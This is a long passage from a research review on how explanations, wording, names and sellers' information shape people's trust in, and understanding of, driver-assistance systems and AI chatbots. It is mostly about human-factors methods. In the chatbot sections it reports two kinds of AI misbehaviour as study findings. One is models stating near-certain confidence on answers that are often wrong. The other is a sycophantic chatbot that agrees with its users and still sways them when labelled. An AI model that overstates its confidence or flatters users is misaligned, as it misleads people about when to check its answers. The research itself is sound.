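In the first study, 31 people played Tetris while the car drove and overtook other vehicles. They rated their trust on a scale from 1 to 7 after each of seven manoeuvres. In the group whose car did not malfunction, average trust rose from 4.88 to 5.72. The other group's car malfunctioned halfway through, signalling, slowing down and stopping at the side of the road. Their average trust fell from 5.69 to 5.06, but returned to 5.74 after the next manoeuvre and ended at 5.99, not detectably different from the first group's final rating.

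An early takeover request also lowered trust only briefly. Trust fell again after another request at the end of the drive and had not recovered by the last rating. The researchers interpret this as more lasting damage, but the drivers had only one more stretch of automated driving in which to regain trust.

It is unclear whether the full recovery of trust after the malfunction is a good thing. The car had broken down once in 23 miles, and people trusted it as much as a car that had not. They may have reasoned that a car that stops itself safely has done its job. Nobody had to prevent a crash, so the result is weak evidence of how much people would trust a car after narrowly avoiding one.

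The second experiment tested whether explaining malfunctions in advance protects trust. About half of the 47 participants learned that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a lorry, could confuse the sensors and make the car stop, and they experienced such a stop in a practice drive. The others learned only that the car would go into a safe mode if it malfunctioned. Trust before the main drive was about the same in both groups (5.19 and 5.33), so the explanation had not lowered it.

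When the car then malfunctioned, average trust fell from 5.60 to 5.13 among people who had not received the explanation and from 5.75 to 5.67 among people who had. The researchers conclude that an explanation can prevent the drop. But they tested each group's trend separately and found a significant dip only in the group without the explanation, which is weaker evidence than a direct test of whether the dips differed. Each group also had only 11 or 12 people. The informed drivers had experienced an earlier malfunction, so familiarity may have helped them more than the explanation did. By the end of the drive, trust was almost identical in the two groups.

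The drivers in Beggiato's study who received the idealised description did not regain their trust. They met the same undisclosed problems on every drive, whereas the Ulm participants met one malfunction, after which the car worked. A single surprise may do little harm to trust if good performance follows. Advance information probably matters more when drivers will meet a system's limit repeatedly.

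### A reminder of duties or a promise of benefits

Souders and colleagues tested a much smaller difference in what drivers hear. Their 134 participants watched a video about the levels of driving automation and the simulated car they would use. The car was Level 3, meaning it drives itself in certain conditions but needs the driver to take over when it asks. For half, the video ended with a reminder to watch the road and be ready to take over. For the others, it ended with benefits that more advanced cars might bring, such as fewer crashes caused by human error and more free time while commuting.

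Participants then took three drives of seven to ten minutes while entering sums on a tablet. Each drive ended in a doubtful situation. In the first, the car changed lanes late and passed close to a slower vehicle. In the second, a bus hid a broken-down vehicle, and the driver had to take over. In the third, the car braked late.

The ending of the video made almost no difference. People who heard about future benefits rated themselves as more familiar with such systems, but the groups did not differ detectably in trust, in how much they watched the road or in how well they took over. Drivers took control 163 times in the reminder group and 158 times in the future-benefits group. There were three collisions, two of them in the reminder group.

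Endings of this sort may still be harmful. In the eye-tracking data, the promise group spent an estimated 14 per cent less time looking at the road, but the plausible range runs from 36 per cent less to 15 per cent more. Both groups had also watched the same explanation of the driver's role and believed that their pay depended partly on driving safely, which gave everyone a reason to be careful.

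An earlier experiment by Körber and colleagues, which Souders and colleagues describe, used a stronger contrast between groups and produced larger effects. It used a video, a text and a practice drive to raise trust in one group and lower it in another. The high-trust group watched the road less, took over more dangerously and was more likely to crash. But the low-trust group had practised a critical takeover resembling the one in the test, while the high-trust group had practised an easy one. This difference in practice may explain the difference in crashes even if trust had no effect.

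Experience changed behaviour more than the video did in Souders and colleagues' own study. The share of time participants spent looking at the road fell by about a fifth from one drive to the next, but their takeovers became safer. The shortest time to collision (how long the cars would have taken to collide if neither had changed course or speed) grew by about three-quarters of a second per drive. Souders and colleagues credit practice, but everyone met the three situations in the same order, so the later ones may have been easier to handle.

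### Positive and negative wording

A maker can describe the same reliability as a chance of success or a chance of failure. People often react more strongly to possible losses than to equivalent gains, so describing the chance of failure might lower trust. Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested this with 30 people, nearly all students, in a driving simulator in Munich (*Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust*).

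Each participant took 16 short rides through fog to a junction, where the car reported whether it had detected an obstacle and suggested braking or driving on. The participant had seven seconds to choose. The car's reports were right 100, 75 or 50 per cent of the time, with ten people at each level. Before every ride, participants read a sentence about the car's reliability that gave no percentage. At the middle level, for example, they read that the car had either a "relatively high chance" of success or a "relatively low chance" of failure.

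| Reliability | Trust (1 to 5) | Situation awareness (1 to 5) | Followed the car's suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.05 | 2.74 | 100% |
| 75% | 3.40 | 3.05 | 76% |
| 50% | 3.09 | 3.26 | 52% |

The wording had no detectable effect on any measure. Trust was slightly higher after the negative version (3.56 against 3.47), the opposite of what loss aversion would predict. Some participants said they had not noticed a difference between the versions, and one had become numb to them after so many rides. Another wanted to know exactly what the adverbs meant. At the lowest level, even the positive version was not reassuring, because it described a "low chance" of success. The experiment shows that a repeated, vague sentence does little when people can see the junction. It did not test a single figure on a sales page, such as "99 per cent safe" against "fails once in 100 trips".

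The study also can't separate the effect of what people read from the effect of what they saw, because the description always matched the car's true reliability. Participants followed the suggestion almost exactly as often as it was right and made the correct choice on 98 per cent of rides, so they were evidently checking the junction and overruling the car when it was wrong. Few drivers get such clear evidence, such a simple choice and several seconds to make it.

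### More trust, less attention

In Li and colleagues' experiment, people trusted the more reliable car more but reported being less aware of their surroundings. One participant with the perfectly reliable car said she had almost stopped watching her surroundings by the last few rides. If this is common, greater reliability makes drivers worse at catching the remaining failures.

The statistics make the result look firmer than it is. Li and colleagues analysed 480 ratings as though they were independent, but they came from 30 people, and one person's ratings tend to resemble each other. If two ratings by the same person have a correlation of 0.5, the 160 ratings at each level of reliability are worth only

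160 ÷ (1 + 15 × 0.5) ≈ 19

independent ones. On that assumption, the difference in trust between the perfect car and the worst one is still much too large to be chance. The corresponding difference in situation awareness is probably real, but the differences between neighbouring levels could easily be chance.

The situation awareness measure is also doubtful. It averages participants' ratings of nine things, including how unstable, complex and changeable the situation was. An unreliable car can make a junction seem more unstable and complex, which could raise the score even if the driver notices nothing more. Eye-tracking and side-task data are better evidence of attention. In Souders and colleagues' study, drivers looked at the road less as they gained experience, although their trust ratings barely changed, so lower attention does not always come from higher trust.

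Watching a reliable system less is not necessarily a mistake. What matters for safety is how many failures the driver does not catch. If the system fails *f* times over some distance and the driver catches a share *c* of the failures, the number that get through is

*f* × (1 − *c*)

Suppose one system fails ten times in 10,000 kilometres and its watchful driver catches 95 per cent of the failures, so that 0.5 get through on average. A better system fails once over the same distance, but its driver is relaxed and pays less attention. If she catches 70 per cent of failures, 0.3 get through and she is safer than the first driver. If she catches 40 per cent, 0.6 get through and she is less safe. The two drivers are equally safe if she catches half.

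Neither Li and colleagues nor Souders and colleagues measured this balance. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the car with the least attentive passengers never made a mistake, so their inattention could not harm them. Studying the dangerous case, a system that works for months and then fails, would take far more driving than anyone did in these experiments.

### From the simulator to years of driving

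Simulators let researchers expose every participant to the same rare failure and time their reactions without hurting anyone. But as in the online experiments, failures happen much more often than in ordinary use. In Souders and colleagues' study, participants met a doubtful situation about every nine minutes. A driver who uses automation for 200 hours a year and meets one such situation a year would go 12,000 minutes between them, more than a thousand times as long. People in a simulator probably expect something to happen and stay more alert than they would on an ordinary commute.

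Other differences have the opposite effect. A crash in a simulator hurts nobody, so participants may take risks they would avoid in a real car. Experimenters also told participants to do the side tasks, and sometimes promised them a reward, whereas drivers on the road choose whether to pick up their phones. Because these differences push in opposite directions, simulators are better at showing which group of drivers reacts sooner than at predicting how many drivers will crash.

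The simulated car may also behave differently from the one people eventually buy. Manser and colleagues built theirs before any comparable car was on sale, and they warn that real cars may work better and shape trust differently. After the second drive, their participants scored 73.8 per cent on knowledge questions about a car that handled every difficulty, and 58.0 per cent on questions about one that wobbled when lane markings faded. Good performance may help people understand a system, or it may just be easier to answer questions about a car that copes with everything.

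The longest of these studies of individual drivers lasted two months and covered about 370 kilometres. Trust and acceptance stabilised within that distance, but the researchers chose the route and every driver had read the manual. Buyers choose their own roads and often skip the manual, and some may stop using a feature after one frightening experience. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Longer Term Exposure and Drivers Mental Models of ADAS Technology* (2022) came closer to ordinary use by following new owners for their first six months.

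Outside the laboratory, drivers must also want the information. Greatbatch, Young and colleagues (2025), in *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems*, asked people to drive a new electric car for 107 miles using its automation, and offered them training without telling them to use it. More than 80 per cent of those who could play short interactive lessons while driving completed most or all of them. Participants were significantly more likely to report using these lessons than a video to watch while parked or a booklet on the passenger seat.

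This is encouraging, because drivers in the same project's focus groups said they mostly learned by trial and error, which teaches them only the limits they happen to meet. But the participants knew they were in a study, and the lessons started at places the researchers had chosen as safe on a quiet route. The study measured whether people would take the training, not whether they drove better afterwards.

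## Studies of AI assistants, whose reliability differs from task to task

A carmaker can list the situations its adaptive cruise control cannot handle, because the system has one job. A chatbot's user may ask for a recipe, a contract clause and an explanation of a rash, and the chatbot may be much better at some of these than at others. Suppose it answers 98 per cent of grammar questions correctly but only 60 per cent of tax questions. If nine in ten of the developer's test questions are about grammar and the rest are about tax, the developer can truthfully report an accuracy of 94 per cent, but a user who asks only about tax will get a wrong answer two times in five. She cannot learn from the overall figure which kinds of question the chatbot often gets wrong.

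### Learning where a system fails

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) use the term "error boundary" for the line between the cases a system gets right and those it gets wrong. A user's mental model includes her own idea of where this boundary lies. If she is mistaken, she will accept some wrong answers or reject some right ones.

Bansal and colleagues studied how people learn an error boundary by building a game in which workers on Mechanical Turk inspected objects on an imaginary assembly line. An AI called Marvin recommended whether to label each object defective. Workers who accepted its recommendation earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 if it was wrong. They could also press a button that worked out the answer, which earned nothing. The game assigned the defects by an arbitrary rule, so workers could earn a high score only by learning when Marvin failed.

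With these payoffs, accepting a recommendation is worthwhile only if Marvin has more than an 80 per cent chance of being right. If Marvin is right 85 per cent of the time overall, someone who knows only that figure should accept every recommendation, and will earn an average of 1 cent per object. Someone who knows exactly which 15 per cent are wrong can refuse those and earn an average of 3.4 cents.

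On average, workers' choices moved closer to the best possible ones as they played, though individual progress could be uneven. One worker's Marvin failed on all small circles. She first learned to distrust it on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones and learned to distrust it on those too. She then wrongly trusted it on a red one again before she realised that colour did not matter.

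Learning was harder when the failures followed a more complicated rule, such as "red squares or small circles", and generally when the objects had more features. It was hardest when Marvin erred on 85 per cent of the objects that fitted the rule and 15 per cent of the rest. In that version, the share of workers making the best choice stayed close to half. Workers also had less reason to learn, because accepting a recommendation on an object that didn't fit the rule earned only 1 cent on average instead of 4. But Bansal and colleagues discarded the worst-performing quarter of workers to remove spam, so the results probably make learning look easier than it is.

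They concluded that developers should sometimes choose a slightly less accurate system if its failures are easier to predict. They also cited their earlier work on updates, in which a more accurate version could make people perform worse because it failed on cases where they had learned to trust the system. Both points apply to chatbots, which developers update often. But requests to a chatbot can vary in far more ways than coloured shapes, and users seldom find out straight away whether an answer was right.

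### Generalising from one answer to the next

Users who have no list of a chatbot's weak spots must guess them from the answers they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan studied these guesses in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024). Respondents estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard test sets, in subjects from law to logic puzzles.

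For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one did not change people's expectations about the other. Vafa and colleagues therefore steered the survey towards pairs that were likely to change expectations, and collected 18,972 responses. A small language model could learn to predict these changes. It predicted that people would be more likely to revise their expectations after seeing a wrong answer (46 per cent) than a right one (32 per cent).

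Some natural inferences were wrong. People who saw a model calculate an economic quantity correctly became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but Meta's Llama-2 got the economics question right and the arithmetic wrong.

Such mistakes matter because users decide what to ask. Vafa and colleagues write the accuracy that a user experiences as

Σ *h*(*x* | *f*) × *t*(*x*, *f*(*x*))

where *h* is the share of her requests to model *f* that consist of question *x*, and *t* is 1 if the model answers it correctly and 0 if not. Since *h* depends on what she believes about the model, a better model can serve her worse. In their example, one model can do only arithmetic, and another can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user might give the first model nothing but arithmetic, and it would never fail. If she concluded that the second could do all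 mathematics and gave it equal amounts of each kind, it would fail a third of the time.

Vafa and colleagues then compared people's expectations with the results of eight models. Expectations fitted GPT-4, the most capable model, best when right and wrong answers counted equally, but worst when wrong answers counted far more, as they might in medicine. Vafa and colleagues concluded that large models can inspire false confidence. The evidence that GPT-4 fitted worst is thin, because scores when wrong answers counted most ranged only from 0.379 for GPT-4 to 0.392 for the best-fitting model. Those scores depend almost entirely on how much people doubted the answers that were wrong. They imply that people gave every model slightly more than a 60 per cent chance of being right on questions it got wrong, and GPT-4 perhaps one or two points more than the others. The scores also give a model no credit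 for making fewer mistakes. There is stronger evidence that people were too confident in all eight models on the questions the models got wrong.

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) suggest in *Human Learning about AI* that people make such mistakes because they expect an AI to find hard what humans find hard. They gave ChatGPT 414 school mathematics problems, and it got 82 per cent right, compared with 67 per cent for the people they tested. How hard people found a problem was unrelated to whether ChatGPT solved it. But for every 10-point rise in the share of people who failed a problem, participants lowered their estimates of ChatGPT's success by about 3 percentage points, compared with 6.5 points when they predicted another person's results.

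This belief can lead people to use an AI for everything or for nothing. In a second experiment, 117 people assigned problems either to a human or to ChatGPT. Humans did better on a set that was easy for people, and ChatGPT did better on a hard set, so the best choice was to split the work. After 60 practice decisions with feedback, 34 per cent of participants still gave all the work to ChatGPT when it had a name and a human-like manner, compared with 15 per cent when it was presented as a "black box".

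Dreyfuss and Raux also tested a real chatbot, Dewey, which answers parenting questions. Parents and expectant parents saw useless answers that Dewey had given. Some were mistakes a person might make, such as explaining where to fit a car seat when asked which brand to buy. Others were strange, such as giving advice on baby food in reply to the same question. Of the people who saw the strange mistakes, 39 per cent chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49 per cent of those who saw the more reasonable ones. Most of Dewey's answers are very useful, so a strange mistake is a poor guide to its general quality, but the participants could not have known this because the researchers had picked out failures to show them.

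### How sure an answer sounds

Users also judge an answer by its wording. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's internal confidence, the probability it assigns to its own answer, which users don't normally see. Each of the 301 participants read 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

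In a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the models' internal confidence was higher for the right answer about 75 to 78 per cent of the time. People who read the models' ordinary explanations were more confident in the right answer only about 59 to 60 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. The models therefore had useful information about which answers to doubt, but the explanations left most of it out.

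On the multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated the models' accuracy. Steyvers and colleagues had deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the two models tested on them were right only 50 and 55 per cent of the time. People would probably overestimate accuracy less on an ordinary mix of questions.

In a second experiment, the models opened their explanations with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and people's confidence rose and fell accordingly. Longer explanations also raised people's confidence but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues then calculated that if people had seen only wording that matched the model's internal confidence, their estimates would have been more accurate and they would have distinguished better between right and wrong answers.

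Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because most of them knew too little about the subjects to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. A warning may help people at home more, because they can look the answer up.

The models in these experiments are now old, but newer ones still express too much confidence. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of AI systems from six laboratories, asked each system to rate its confidence in its answers from 0 to 100. In the audit's "clean" condition, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol gave 123 answers a rating of 90 or more, with an average of 98.5, and 83 per cent of them were right. About 21 were wrong, where the ratings implied two. Li and Steyvers found that people can learn to discount an overconfident AI with enough feedback, but ratings that are nearly always 98 don't help them decide which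 answers to check. Anthropic's Fable 5 gave a wider range of ratings.

Language models may keep using wording that sounds certain partly because people like it. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites the suggestion that people prefer answers that sound certain and that developers train models on people's preferences.

### Confidence displays and warnings

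A chatbot could show its confidence separately from its answer. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight users about such displays. All eight wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what a percentage would mean. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked, so she would not need to. Several changed their interpretation during the interview.

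Warren and colleagues showed each of 5,151 American users of AI a single prepared exchange with a chatbot about gardening, mathematics or medicine. The answer appeared either alone or with a confidence label or percentage, icons for the sources, or sources with a sentence on how well they agreed. The displays slightly affected how accurate and trustworthy the chatbot seemed, but these effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct. People were sceptical about medical answers whichever display they saw.

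A single answer is weak evidence about a display, though. Even if a chatbot's "85 per cent" is accurate, about one in seven answers with that label will be wrong, so one mistake is not a good reason to give up on the label. The experiment could not show whether people would learn to use the displays over many questions.

In a separate survey by Warren and colleagues of 1,000 Americans who use AI at least monthly, only 39 said they never checked a chatbot's answers and 14 said they always did. Those who checked mostly looked for more information online or read the chatbot's sources, and seldom asked it how confident it was. Respondents may have overstated how much they check, since Warren and colleagues also cite research in which people often did not open links to sources.

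Warning people about a chatbot's general fault may change what they think of the chatbot without protecting them from the fault. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people used a sycophantic chatbot, one that tends to agree with its user. Labels disclosing this tendency slightly lowered trust, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but did not reduce the chatbot's influence. A label disclosing only that the chatbot was an AI had no detectable effect even on trust.

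### Teaching people how a writing assistant works

Rismani and colleagues tested whether a fuller explanation makes people check an AI's work more carefully. They recruited 48 people who knew little about AI writing assistants and gave each up to 20 minutes to write a cover letter for a customer service job. The assistant offered up to five ways to continue the text whenever the writer pressed a key, and the writer could steer it by typing instructions. The researchers altered the assistant so that two of every five suggestions contained a spelling or grammatical mistake.

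Half the participants watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant, which gave them a functional mental model. The other half watched a nine-minute video that also explained how the assistant worked, to give them a structural one. The longer video explained, for example, that a language model writes a set of suggestions and the program filters them before showing any. Rismani and colleagues expected the second group to steer the assistant more, accept fewer faulty suggestions and write better letters.

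| Measure | How to use it | How it works as well |
|---|---|---|
| Knew that the program filters suggestions | 21% | 79% |
| Requests for suggestions per 100 words | 7.1 | 7.4 |
| Accepted suggestions per request | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Accepted suggestions that contained a mistake | 15% | 23% |
| Faulty suggestions accepted per 100 words | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Ease of use (1 to 5) | 3.88 | 4.38 |

People who watched the longer video learned what it was meant to teach, but it made no detectable difference to how often they asked for, accepted or edited suggestions. They gave the assistant somewhat more detailed instructions. The checking program Grammarly found more mistakes in their letters, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. In a 300-word letter, they would have accepted about three faulty suggestions, compared with about two in the other group. Two of the researchers rated the letters for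 relevance, clarity and tone, and found no difference.

Both groups checked the suggestions to some extent. People who picked suggestions blindly would have chosen a faulty one 40 per cent of the time, and in interviews, participants in both groups described avoiding the mistakes or correcting them afterwards.

Rismani and colleagues suggest that people trusted the assistant too much because the explanation made it seem more competent. The detail about filtering may have contributed, since people could assume that the program filters out bad suggestions, but the experiment did not test this. The explanation also could not have helped people predict the mistakes, because the program inserted them at random. In Bansal and colleagues' terms, the error boundary had no pattern to learn, so people could reliably catch the mistakes only by reading every suggestion.

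It is uncertain whether explaining how the assistant worked led people to accept more faulty suggestions. Two-thirds of the people who watched the short video were native speakers of English, compared with 42 per cent of the others. After the analysis adjusted for native language, the difference in faulty suggestions accepted was no longer statistically significant. In a pilot with eight people, the result went the other way. Among those who learned only how to use the assistant, 22 per cent of accepted suggestions were faulty, compared with 11 per cent among those who also learned how it worked. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that such an explanation improves checking, but the evidence that it makes checking worse is weaker.

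### Showing several answers to the same question

Chatbots can give different answers to the same question because they choose their words partly at random. Most show only one answer, which may make it seem more certain than it is. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) showed 19 people, nearly all students, one answer from GPT-4 to a question, ten answers to the same question, and another ten with the similarities highlighted. They found no significant differences in trust, workload or how human the system seemed. With so few people, spread over four questions, the study could have missed even large effects.

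In interviews, participants said they had compared the answers with one another. Some took agreement as a sign that the system was reliable. One participant said frequent disagreement would lower their trust, but also took the extra facts in differing answers as a sign that the system was knowledgeable, whether or not all the facts were true.

Agreement among an AI assistant's answers to the same question can mislead users. Swoopes and colleagues reproduce ten answers to a question about which of three women has an elder brother. Keira, the oldest in her family, and Clarissa, the youngest in hers, each have a brother, and Olive has a sister. The correct answer is Clarissa, but eight of the ten answers begin by naming Keira, and several contradict themselves a few sentences later. A user who trusted the majority would have been wrong, while one who read the reasoning would have seen a problem.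 Seeing several answers helps most when the system's mistakes vary from one attempt to the next. If the system repeats the same mistake, the extra answers make that mistake look better supported.

### What users make of published test results

AI developers publish their models' benchmark scores, and leaderboards rank models by such scores or by users' votes. Model cards and system cards describe a model's intended uses, test results (often including safety tests) and known limits. There seems to be no study of how ordinary users read any of these, so the nearest evidence comes from studies of specialists and of other kinds of documents.

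Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026), in *The Trust Paradox*, interviewed eight computer science researchers about leaderboards of AI models. Five knew little or nothing about leaderboards before the study, and one did not know what the columns of scores meant. Seven chose models mainly on recommendations from colleagues or other people they trusted. The participants distrusted the rankings but still used them as a rough guide, and they preferred rankings based on users' votes to those based on fixed tests. Eight people from one university's network cannot represent even computer scientists, but if some researchers in the field overlook leaderboards, most of the public probably does too.

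Shorter documents are easier to use. *Impact Assessment Card* (2025) compared a one-page-style summary of an AI system's risks and benefits with a full report, using 65 developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 ordinary people. All three groups preferred the card, the ordinary people most strongly. But emails that ordinary people wrote with its help scored 2.92 on average, compared with 3.59 for the compliance experts, so people may like a document and still be less able than experts to act on it. All participants in *Interactive Model Cards* (2022) likewise doubted that an analyst without expertise would understand a model card or know what to do with it.

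*What's documented in AI?* (2024) measured how adding model cards to models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, affected downloads, and found a moderate effect. A model with a card may look better maintained, so the result does not show that anyone understood the card or chose a more suitable model because of it.

Researchers do not know whether someone who reads that a chatbot scored 90 per cent on examination questions expects it to be right about her tax return. Experiments on how people generalise from a chatbot's answers suggest that she might, especially if she thinks the examination is harder than her own question, but they showed people single answers rather than scores. Researchers also do not know how people react to safety results. If a developer reported that testers got a model to give dangerous advice in 2 per cent of attempts, readers could be alarmed,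 or could take the report as a sign that the developer is careful. The figure would mean little to them unless they knew how hard the testers had tried.

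## What users of products on the market are told and believe

Drivers who buy a car with adaptive cruise control rarely get a description of the system as complete as those in the simulator studies. They may hear a few minutes of explanation from a salesperson, see an advertisement, and never open the manual. Researchers have asked owners what they remember being told and tested what they know about the system.

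### What sellers say

Boelhouwer, van den Beukel and colleagues (2020) surveyed drivers and car sellers across the Netherlands for *How are car buyers and car sellers currently informed about ADAS?* Almost a quarter of the drivers had received no information about the driver assistance systems in the car they bought. Of those who had, only 9 per cent could try the systems before taking the car home. Almost 40 per cent of the sellers had themselves received too little information about the systems, or none.

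In *Perceptions of and Experiences with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Mason, Reyes and colleagues (2026) asked in more detail what sellers had said. Their online survey of 3,466 drivers included 1,807 who had bought a car with adaptive cruise control in the previous five years.

| What buyers remembered about the seller | New car | Used car |
|---|---|---|
| Said that the car had adaptive cruise control | 67% | 54% |
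| Explained how to switch it on and off | 34% | 23% |
| Explained when it might not work as expected | 12% | 6% |
| Gave a positive opinion of it | 47% | 36% |
| Gave a negative opinion of it | 1% | 1% |

Sellers were about four times as likely to praise the system to a new-car buyer as to explain where it might fail. Some buyers may have been warned and then forgotten, since drivers in Beggiato's study forgot limits that they had read about but never encountered. Those buyers would be no better prepared on the road than buyers who were never warned.

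New-car buyers heard more about adaptive cruise control than used-car buyers but did not know more about it. They answered 64.7 per cent of true-or-false questions about the system correctly, compared with 65.1 per cent for used-car buyers. Since guessing would get half of such questions right, a person could score 65 per cent by knowing 30 per cent of the answers and guessing the rest. More new-car buyers than used-car buyers gave their own understanding the highest rating (44 against 38 per cent). The extra information may have made them more confident without teaching them the system's limits, although new-car buyers were also older and richer.

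Many owners were unsure even about basic functions. When Mason and colleagues asked new-car buyers whether their cruise control worked in stop-and-go traffic, 35 per cent said yes, 30 per cent said no and 31 per cent did not know. The correct answer depends on the car, so the survey does not show how many of those who said yes or no were wrong.

### What owners know

Newer systems are harder to picture because one name can cover many functions. Some cars change lanes, recognise traffic lights and watch the driver as well as holding speed and lane position. Huang, He and colleagues, in *Beyond adaptive cruise control and lane centering control*, tested 287 Chinese owners of such cars, about half of them Teslas. The owners rated 49 statements about what their system could and could not do, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). The researchers scored each owner by the average distance,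 *d*, between these ratings and the right answers:

score = 100 × (1 − *d*/5)

An owner who chose ratings at random would score about 50. An owner who leaned slightly towards the right answer every time, for example by choosing 4 for a true statement, would score 60.

Owners scored an average of 60.4. Average scores were highest for adaptive cruise control (68.4), lower for the system's limits (62.2), and close to chance for lane centring (56.2) and the newer functions (56.0). Only 27 owners (9 per cent) had a relatively strong understanding of both adaptive cruise control and lane centring, and this group did worst on the newer functions.

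The scoring method somewhat understates what owners knew, because a cautious person who chose 5 for a true statement lost 20 points on it. Huang and colleagues also used one answer key for several brands whose systems may differ. Even so, the scores contrast with how owners rated their own familiarity with driver assistance, which averaged 8.2 out of 10. Owners who claimed more familiarity tended to understand the systems better, so self-ratings are somewhat useful for comparing owners, but a high rating does not show that an owner knows enough. The owners also do not represent Chinese drivers in general, because Huang and colleagues recruited them through car forums and owners' groups, and 262 of the 287 were men.

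### Six months with a new car

*An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers' Mental Models* (Carney, Gaspar and colleagues, 2022), a six-month AAA Foundation study, tracked whether owners learn from using their cars. It recruited 39 people who had bought their first car with adaptive cruise control within the previous six weeks, and 37 finished. Participants took the same test of 20 true-or-false questions and three open-ended ones six times, and rated their confidence in their true-or-false answers.

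| Average score | Start | After six months |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 68.6% | 74.9% |
| Questions about what the system does | 89.5% | 87.8% |
| Questions about its limits | 57.5% | 65.9% |
| Confidence | 70.6% | 84.1% |

Owners already knew what the system did when the study began. Their confidence rose much more clearly than their knowledge of its limits, which seems to have improved only a little and perhaps by chance.

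Twelve of the 37 owners ended the study with high confidence (89.8 per cent) and a mediocre score (67.0 per cent). Over the six months, their confidence had risen by 18.5 points while their scores had fallen by 3.6. However, Carney and colleagues grouped owners by their final results, so some people who merely had a bad day on the last test would have landed in the group that seemed to get worse.

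At the end, 27 owners drove in a simulator through three situations in which the system did not respond. Taught and untaught drivers had faced the same situations in the foundation's 2020 simulator study. The owners' scores on the knowledge test fell between those of the two earlier groups, and their reactions broadly did too. The owners reacted to a vehicle off-centre in the lane about as fast as taught drivers and faster than untaught ones. They reacted to a slow motorcycle more slowly than taught drivers. In the work zone, their reactions did not differ detectably from those of either group.

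Carney and colleagues conclude that six months of use taught drivers less than a short but thorough introduction. They are probably right about how much an introduction can convey, but the drivers who received one had probably also learned the material more recently. The study didn't measure how much they would have remembered after six months of ordinary driving. Nobody tested the owners in the simulator at the start, so it is also unclear whether their driving had improved. Taking the same test repeatedly may have prompted some owners to look up the answers, in which case owners outside the study learn even less.

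Owners may learn slowly because situations that would teach them about the system are rare. In the simulator study by Pradhan and colleagues for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, drivers who met only routine difficulties needed four drives to understand the system as well as drivers who met rare difficulties understood it after one. Novakazi, Orlovska and colleagues (2020) reached a similar conclusion about real driving in *Stepping over the Threshold*, after logging the use of driver assistance in 132 Volvos for seven months and interviewing 12 of the drivers. The drivers' understanding changed when a situation challenged their expectations, rather than simply with time, and their preconceptions about the system also mattered. Ten of the 132 drivers switched the systems on no more than four times in the seven months, so they had almost no chance to correct a mistaken belief through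 experience. All 12 interviewees worked for Volvo, so other owners may well understand less.

### Names as claims

Almost everyone learns a product's name, even people who never speak to a salesperson. The name can suggest how much the system does and how closely its user needs to watch it, but it doesn't include a failure rate.

*What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) tested how the names of driver assistance systems affect what drivers think is safe to do while using them. It reports a telephone survey for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. Each driver in a nationally representative sample of 2,005 heard two of five product names, chosen at random, and said which activities would be safe while the system was on. The names were Autopilot (Tesla), Super Cruise (Cadillac), Driving Assistant Plus (BMW), ProPilot Assist (Nissan) and Traffic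 Jam Assist (Audi and Acura). The interviewers did not mention the brands or describe the systems, all of which steered and controlled speed but needed the driver's constant attention.

According to IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), 48 per cent of people asked about Autopilot thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33 per cent or fewer for each of the other system names. Six per cent thought it would be safe to nap with Autopilot, compared with 3 per cent for the others.

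The survey chose at random which names each person heard, so differences between the people are unlikely to explain these gaps. Many respondents had probably heard of Tesla's Autopilot, though, so their answers may reflect advertising and news coverage as well as the name itself. Tesla told Digital Trends that the survey did not represent its owners or people with experience of Autopilot. That is a fair objection to applying the 48 per cent figure to owners. The survey is better evidence of what a shopper, a passenger or someone borrowing the car might assume.

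*Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (IIHS, 2022) reports a later survey of about 600 regular users of three systems. In it, 53 per cent of Super Cruise users, 42 per cent of Autopilot users and 12 per cent of ProPILOT Assist users were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving. People who knew only the names had thought Super Cruise sounded less capable than Autopilot. But Cadillac designed Super Cruise for long periods of hands-free driving, and its television advertisements showed drivers clapping along to a song. For owners, a system's design and advertising may matter more than its name.

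Drivers who say they are comfortable treating their car as self-driving are describing perceived safety more than a mental model. A driver might know that she is supposed to watch the road and still feel safe looking away. But some drivers also seemed to misunderstand the systems. Around 40 per cent of Autopilot and Super Cruise users said that the system had at some point switched off and would not restart, which both systems do when a driver repeatedly ignores warnings. Some of these drivers had confused this lockout with a temporary pause.

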